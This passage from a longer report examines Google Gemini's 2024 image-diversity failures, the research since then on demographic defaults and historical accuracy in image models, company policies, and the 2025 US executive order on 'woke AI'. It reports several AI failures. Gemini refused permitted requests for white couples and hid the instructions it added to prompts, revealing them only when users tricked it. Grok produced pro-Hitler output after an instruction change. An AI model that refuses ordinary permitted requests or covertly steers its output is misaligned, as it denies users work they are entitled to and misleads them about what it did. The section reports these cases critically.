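Solana's prediction of "further clownery" seemed to be borne out within months, in May 2024, when Google's new AI search answers suggested that people eat rocks. His bleakest scenario, in which Google lost the contest in AI and AI then replaced search, has not happened so far. Alphabet was worth $1.7 trillion when he wrote. Fortune (2025) reported that it was approaching $4 trillion by November 2025, having added nearly $1 trillion since mid-October. Search revenue rose 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In early December, Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had declared a code red, three years after Google did.

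Gemini had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google's releases that year were uneven. Fortune counted four releases in 106 days in the Flash line of smaller, faster Gemini models, and contrasted them with the flagship. Google then released the Gemini 4 family, with versions called Carbon, Argon, Hydrogen and Neon. The programmer Simon Willison found its pricing thoroughly confusing. Gemini 4 is among the strongest publicly available model families, and in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis called Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1".

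This record counts against Solana's pessimism, but it is weak evidence about why Gemini drew Black Nazis in 2024. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) listed Google's scale, distribution and cash flow as advantages, and these could outweigh a bad culture or a rushed launch. Axios also noted that opinion about who is ahead changes with each impressive new model. A recovery is strong evidence for one cause over another only if it was much more likely under that cause. Suppose Google had a 70 percent chance of recovering if haste was to blame and a 60 percent chance if DEI was. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put haste at about 54 percent after seeing the recovery. A collapse would also have been weak evidence, since a company can lose a technology race for reasons unrelated to one bad feature.

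Evidence about what Google changed is more useful than its share price. In 2025, people inside the company told Big Technology that Google was making fewer embarrassing mistakes because of Pichai's reorganization and the tone he took after the failures of 2024, including in the memo that called Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable". Solana considered that memo an act of cowardice. If the insiders are right, he misjudged the memo but had a point about the leadership, since firmer direction from the top helped. But they were praising their own employer, and Google also changed its models and testing over the same period, which may explain the improvement instead.

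## How the choice of default values has been handled since

Even if Google had deleted its diversity rules after February 2024, it would still have had to choose a default for a prompt as simple as "a doctor".

### Three ways to draw a doctor

A developer can leave the model's skew uncorrected, match the real workforce, or deliberately show a range of people. *Who Defines Fairness?* reports that, without correction, more than two thirds of the doctors in generated images had light skin and almost none had dark skin. When a language model looked up the profession's actual make-up, it returned 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other. An equal split across those four categories would give each 25 percent.

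Suppose a chatbot draws four doctors at a time. About 21 percent of batches will include at least one Black doctor under the workforce figures, compared with about 68 percent under the equal split. So a user who asks only once will often see no sign that the workforce default corrected anything.

Using real proportions still requires someone to decide whether to match America's doctors or the world's. Some prompts, such as "a happy person", have no statistics to match, and few people would want to copy the statistics that exist for some others. For "a person suspected of a crime", the researchers rejected the racial mix in arrest records because it partly reflects how the police work, and used an equal split across skin tones instead.

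A developer who chooses an equal split may not get one, either. EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed descriptions to the prompt, produced dark-skinned people in 78 percent of pictures of high-status occupations, when the target was 33 percent. The researchers attribute this to captions in the training data, which often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so that adding "light skin" to a prompt hardly changes the picture while adding "dark skin" changes it a great deal. They ran this comparison on a version of Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen 2 may have behaved differently. But the result suggests that a rewriter like the one Solana described could request every group equally and the image model could still produce very few white people, without anyone intending it.

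### Override and disclosure

When Google chose the default, it also decided whether users could override it and whether to tell them about it, perhaps without noticing that these were separate decisions. Gemini did badly on both, refusing explicit requests for white couples and revealing what looked like added words only when users tricked it. If Google had kept the same default but drawn the white couple on request and displayed the rewritten prompt under each picture, users would have had much less to complain about. Historical prompts are harder to handle, because they override the default only by implication.

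Researchers have since built tools that let users set the default. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* lets the user pick the target mix, and it records that mix and the sources. *T-DIG* (2026), a method from October, lets users name the traits that should vary from picture to picture, including ethnicity and gender. Both papers acknowledge that users can also ask for stereotypes or leave a group out.

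Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, had 29 participants each build collages of ten pictures using four image-generation interfaces. The first used the prompt as typed. The second imitated Gemini by rewriting the prompt for diversity, following instructions that had allegedly leaked from OpenAI's DALL-E. The third suggested more attractive wordings. The fourth offered several disputed interpretations of the subject, each with a reason taken from Wikipedia, and let the user choose before it generated any pictures. Participants gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture 48 percent of the time with the fourth interface and 28 percent with the imitation of Gemini, whose pictures they tended to reject as inauthentic or untrue.

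The study was a small laboratory one, and the winning interface differed from the Gemini imitation in both choice and explanation, so it's unclear which mattered. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who disliked Gemini's pictures must dislike diversity. Shaw and colleagues point to *Hamilton*, the acclaimed Broadway musical that cast people of color as the Founding Fathers. Its audience knew about the casting and chose to buy tickets.

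### Measuring accuracy against variety

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure how much diversity instructions reduce historical accuracy. They assembled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, and used Wikipedia and a language model to label the races or sexes present. Two people checked 130 of the records and found about 93 percent correct. The team then had DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion draw the groups, with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used software that guesses race and sex from faces to count who appeared.

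On average, the added phrases reduced factual accuracy by about 11 percent and raised the divergence from the real level of diversity by about 182 percent. One score is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9 percent on it without a diversity phrase and about 56.5 percent with one. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added those facts to the prompt, the score rose to about 69 percent, even with the diversity phrase still in place. Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate pictures of people.

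DALL-E 3 therefore got about a third of the categories wrong even when the prompt didn't ask for diversity. Some of those errors may come from hidden diversity wording, because OpenAI's software automatically rewrites DALL-E prompts. Shaw and colleagues avoided it for that reason. But Stable Diffusion, which Wan's team ran themselves, scored about the same, at 63.7 percent.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, also found that image models get history wrong without any push toward diversity. They had three open models draw 100 ordinary activities in each of ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, with ten pictures per combination, for a total of 30,000. The models put headphones in the 18th century and laptops in the 1930s. In the worst model, Stable Diffusion 3, automated checks flagged anachronisms in a quarter of the 1930s pictures. All three models generally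 drew too many white people, though other groups were suddenly overrepresented in some subjects, such as religion and farming. The demographic findings are rough because the study compared the pictures with GPT-4o's guesses about who would plausibly have been there.

By 2025 most image models were making the opposite mistake from Gemini's. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch et al., 2025) tested nine models on 60 prompts, 20 of them open-ended ("farmer") and 40 with a fixed sex or race ("pope", "samurai"). Nearly all the models, including Google's Imagen 3, respected the fixed traits but showed too narrow a range of people for the open-ended prompts. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range but also made inappropriate changes most often. The paper's classification of prompts is debatable in places, since it lists "Olympic medal winner" among those with a fixed race.

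Friedrich and colleagues also tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Changing race and sex at random produced the same kind of errors as Gemini's. The best method on every measure used a language model to work out which traits the prompt left open before rewriting it. Google had also rewritten prompts, but without that first step. The method is close to what Margaret Mitchell had recommended in 2024, and its success suggests that Google's mistake was in how it rewrote prompts rather than in rewriting them at all.

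*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that factual accuracy trades off against fairness, but this need not contradict these results. A set of doctors can't be 5.8 percent Black and 25 percent Black at once, so a developer has to give up some accuracy or some fairness on that prompt. The same system can still draw both a varied set of doctors and historically accurate Wehrmacht soldiers, because those are different prompts.

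### When different treatment is correct

Language models have a similar problem with written answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) begin *Fairness through Difference Awareness* with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, and add that Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They blame a habit of treating any distinction between groups as prejudice. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

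They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. One asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews (it may). Two models with nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests rarely scored above 75 percent on these. Instructing models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing real differences, and some reversed answers they had got right. Instructing them to notice differences helped more often on the questions that call for different treatment, but also led them to draw distinctions where none belonged.

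*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, an October 2026 follow-up by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, suggests that models have more of this ability than they show. The researchers had models first decide whether group differences mattered in the case at hand, and only then answer. This method gave the best recognition of differences in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four question sets. But correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, so the answer depends less on that decision than the method assumes.

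Zhang's team used only the half of Wang's questions that depend on values, and the "correct" answers to those are open to dispute. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans among college teachers. The listed answer is yes, but many Americans would say no. A test like this can show whether a model applies a given set of values in the right places, but someone has to choose those values first.

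### What Google changed

In July 2024, Google published a set of principles for Gemini, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). In August, it let Gemini generate pictures of people again, at first for paying subscribers, using the newer Imagen 3. Google also added 15 trust and safety roles.

The version of *Our approach to the Gemini app* that Google displayed in 2026 puts the user's instructions first. It says Gemini should follow them "without conveying a particular opinion or set of beliefs unless you tell it to", and should not make assumptions about the user's intent. This would plainly cover a request for a white couple, so Google has now made standing policy of what Raghavan described as an aim in a blog post.

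Google has been less open about the default. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of harmful output, including violence and sexually explicit material, but don't cover who should appear when someone asks for a picture of a doctor. Google promises to try to explain when its guidelines block an answer, but makes no similar promise about changes to a prompt that Gemini does answer. In an update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes filters and "conditional system instructions" that steer output away from harmful or inappropriate content. Users can't judge that steering unless they can read the instructions.

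Brin wanted fewer restrictions of this kind. In a memo to Google DeepMind staff, which Fortune (2025) dates to February 2025, he complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and wrote that the company "can't keep building nanny products". The Verge printed the whole memo in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Fewer filters would help with refusals but would not stop Gemini from generating images of non-white Vikings.

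Brin's memo also told staff to use a prompt where a prompt works, instead of training a separate model, and to avoid "unnecessary technical complexities (such as lora)". This offers only mild support for Solana's report, eleven months earlier, that Google rewrote image prompts with a separate model trained by LoRA. Brin would hardly have warned against the practice if nobody at Google DeepMind was doing it, but the memo doesn't mention images, and engineers use LoRA for many purposes. Brin also asked for "clear responsibility", which Solana's sources had found missing.

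### Other companies' rules, and Grok

OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer rulebooks than Google's. OpenAI's Model Spec separates fixed rules from defaults that developers and users can change, and makes an objective point of view the default. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally not offer unsolicited opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust some of its defaults. Both documents separate defaults from overrides, which Google's system failed to do in 2024.

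Both companies also test for political bias in written answers. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political slants, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. Anthropic published a test that November using 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing political sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed 97 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent and GPT-5 89 percent. Both sets of results call for caution because each company used its own model as the grader, though a competitor's model scored highest in Anthropic's test.

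Paired requests would have been a good check on Gemini in 2024. A tester who asked for a white couple and then a Black couple would have quickly found the unequal refusals. The method is less useful for finding historical errors, because a request for a German soldier in 1943 has no natural counterpart.

Instructions pushing the other way can also misfire, as they did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. In July the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line, and later blamed other instructions that had told Grok to match the tone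 of the posts it was answering.

As with Gemini, a broad instruction seems to have affected conversations its writers hadn't anticipated. But xAI had published its instructions, so outsiders could identify the new line almost immediately, whereas nobody outside Google has seen the preamble that Solana described. Publishing the instructions did not prevent the failure, and the line outsiders found was only part of the cause.

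### The federal order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order says this happened because the developer had trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy, an explanation much closer to Solana's than to Google's. The order doesn't name the model, but Gizmodo took it to be Gemini, as most readers would.

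The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and gives priority to historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order specifically allows a company to satisfy the neutrality principle by publishing its instructions.

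The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

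They may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system. National security systems are exempt.

The rules barely apply to image generators, the kind of product that inspired them. The order covers models that produce language. For image generators, OMB only tells agencies to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. If Solana's description is right, the part of Gemini that added race to the prompts was a language model, so the rules might cover a chatbot built the same way.

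Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy put the guidance into effect through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, dated 8 May 2026. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

The case for the order is stronger than its title suggests. A government may decide what it buys, and the order leaves private customers alone. Hidden political steering in software that officials rely on is a reasonable thing to worry about, whichever way it points, and disclosure is a mild remedy. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model, though it also calls it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far. Writing in Lawfare, one critic thought the rules too weak, since vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts largely escape. (OMB wants agencies to amend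 those contracts where practicable, and before extending them.)

Other critics object that the order replaces one imposed viewpoint with another. A. Prince Albert, who teaches at Georgetown's law school, told TheGrio that it would "hardwire outright biased technologies" into government services. Gizmodo complained that the order ignores the many known biases against people of color. The text gives these critics some grounds, because it names a single ideology, DEI, and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Both are subjects of academic research, and a vendor might reasonably wonder whether accurately summarizing that research would count against it. At the summit where he signed the order, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public (2025). OMB's version of the neutrality principle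 is more even-handed, because it drops the words "such as DEI".

The order also treats the possible defaults unequally. It restricts judgments that developers build in "intentionally", which excludes a skew that a model picks up from its training pictures. If an agency applied the principle to an image generator, a model that drew nearly all doctors with light skin would pass, while one designed to draw a range of skin tones might fail unless the vendor disclosed the design. Truth-seeking can't determine the right default, since there is no fact about what an unspecified doctor looks like. The order gives a clear answer for the Founding Fathers, but for open-ended prompts it mostly favors whatever the training data contained.
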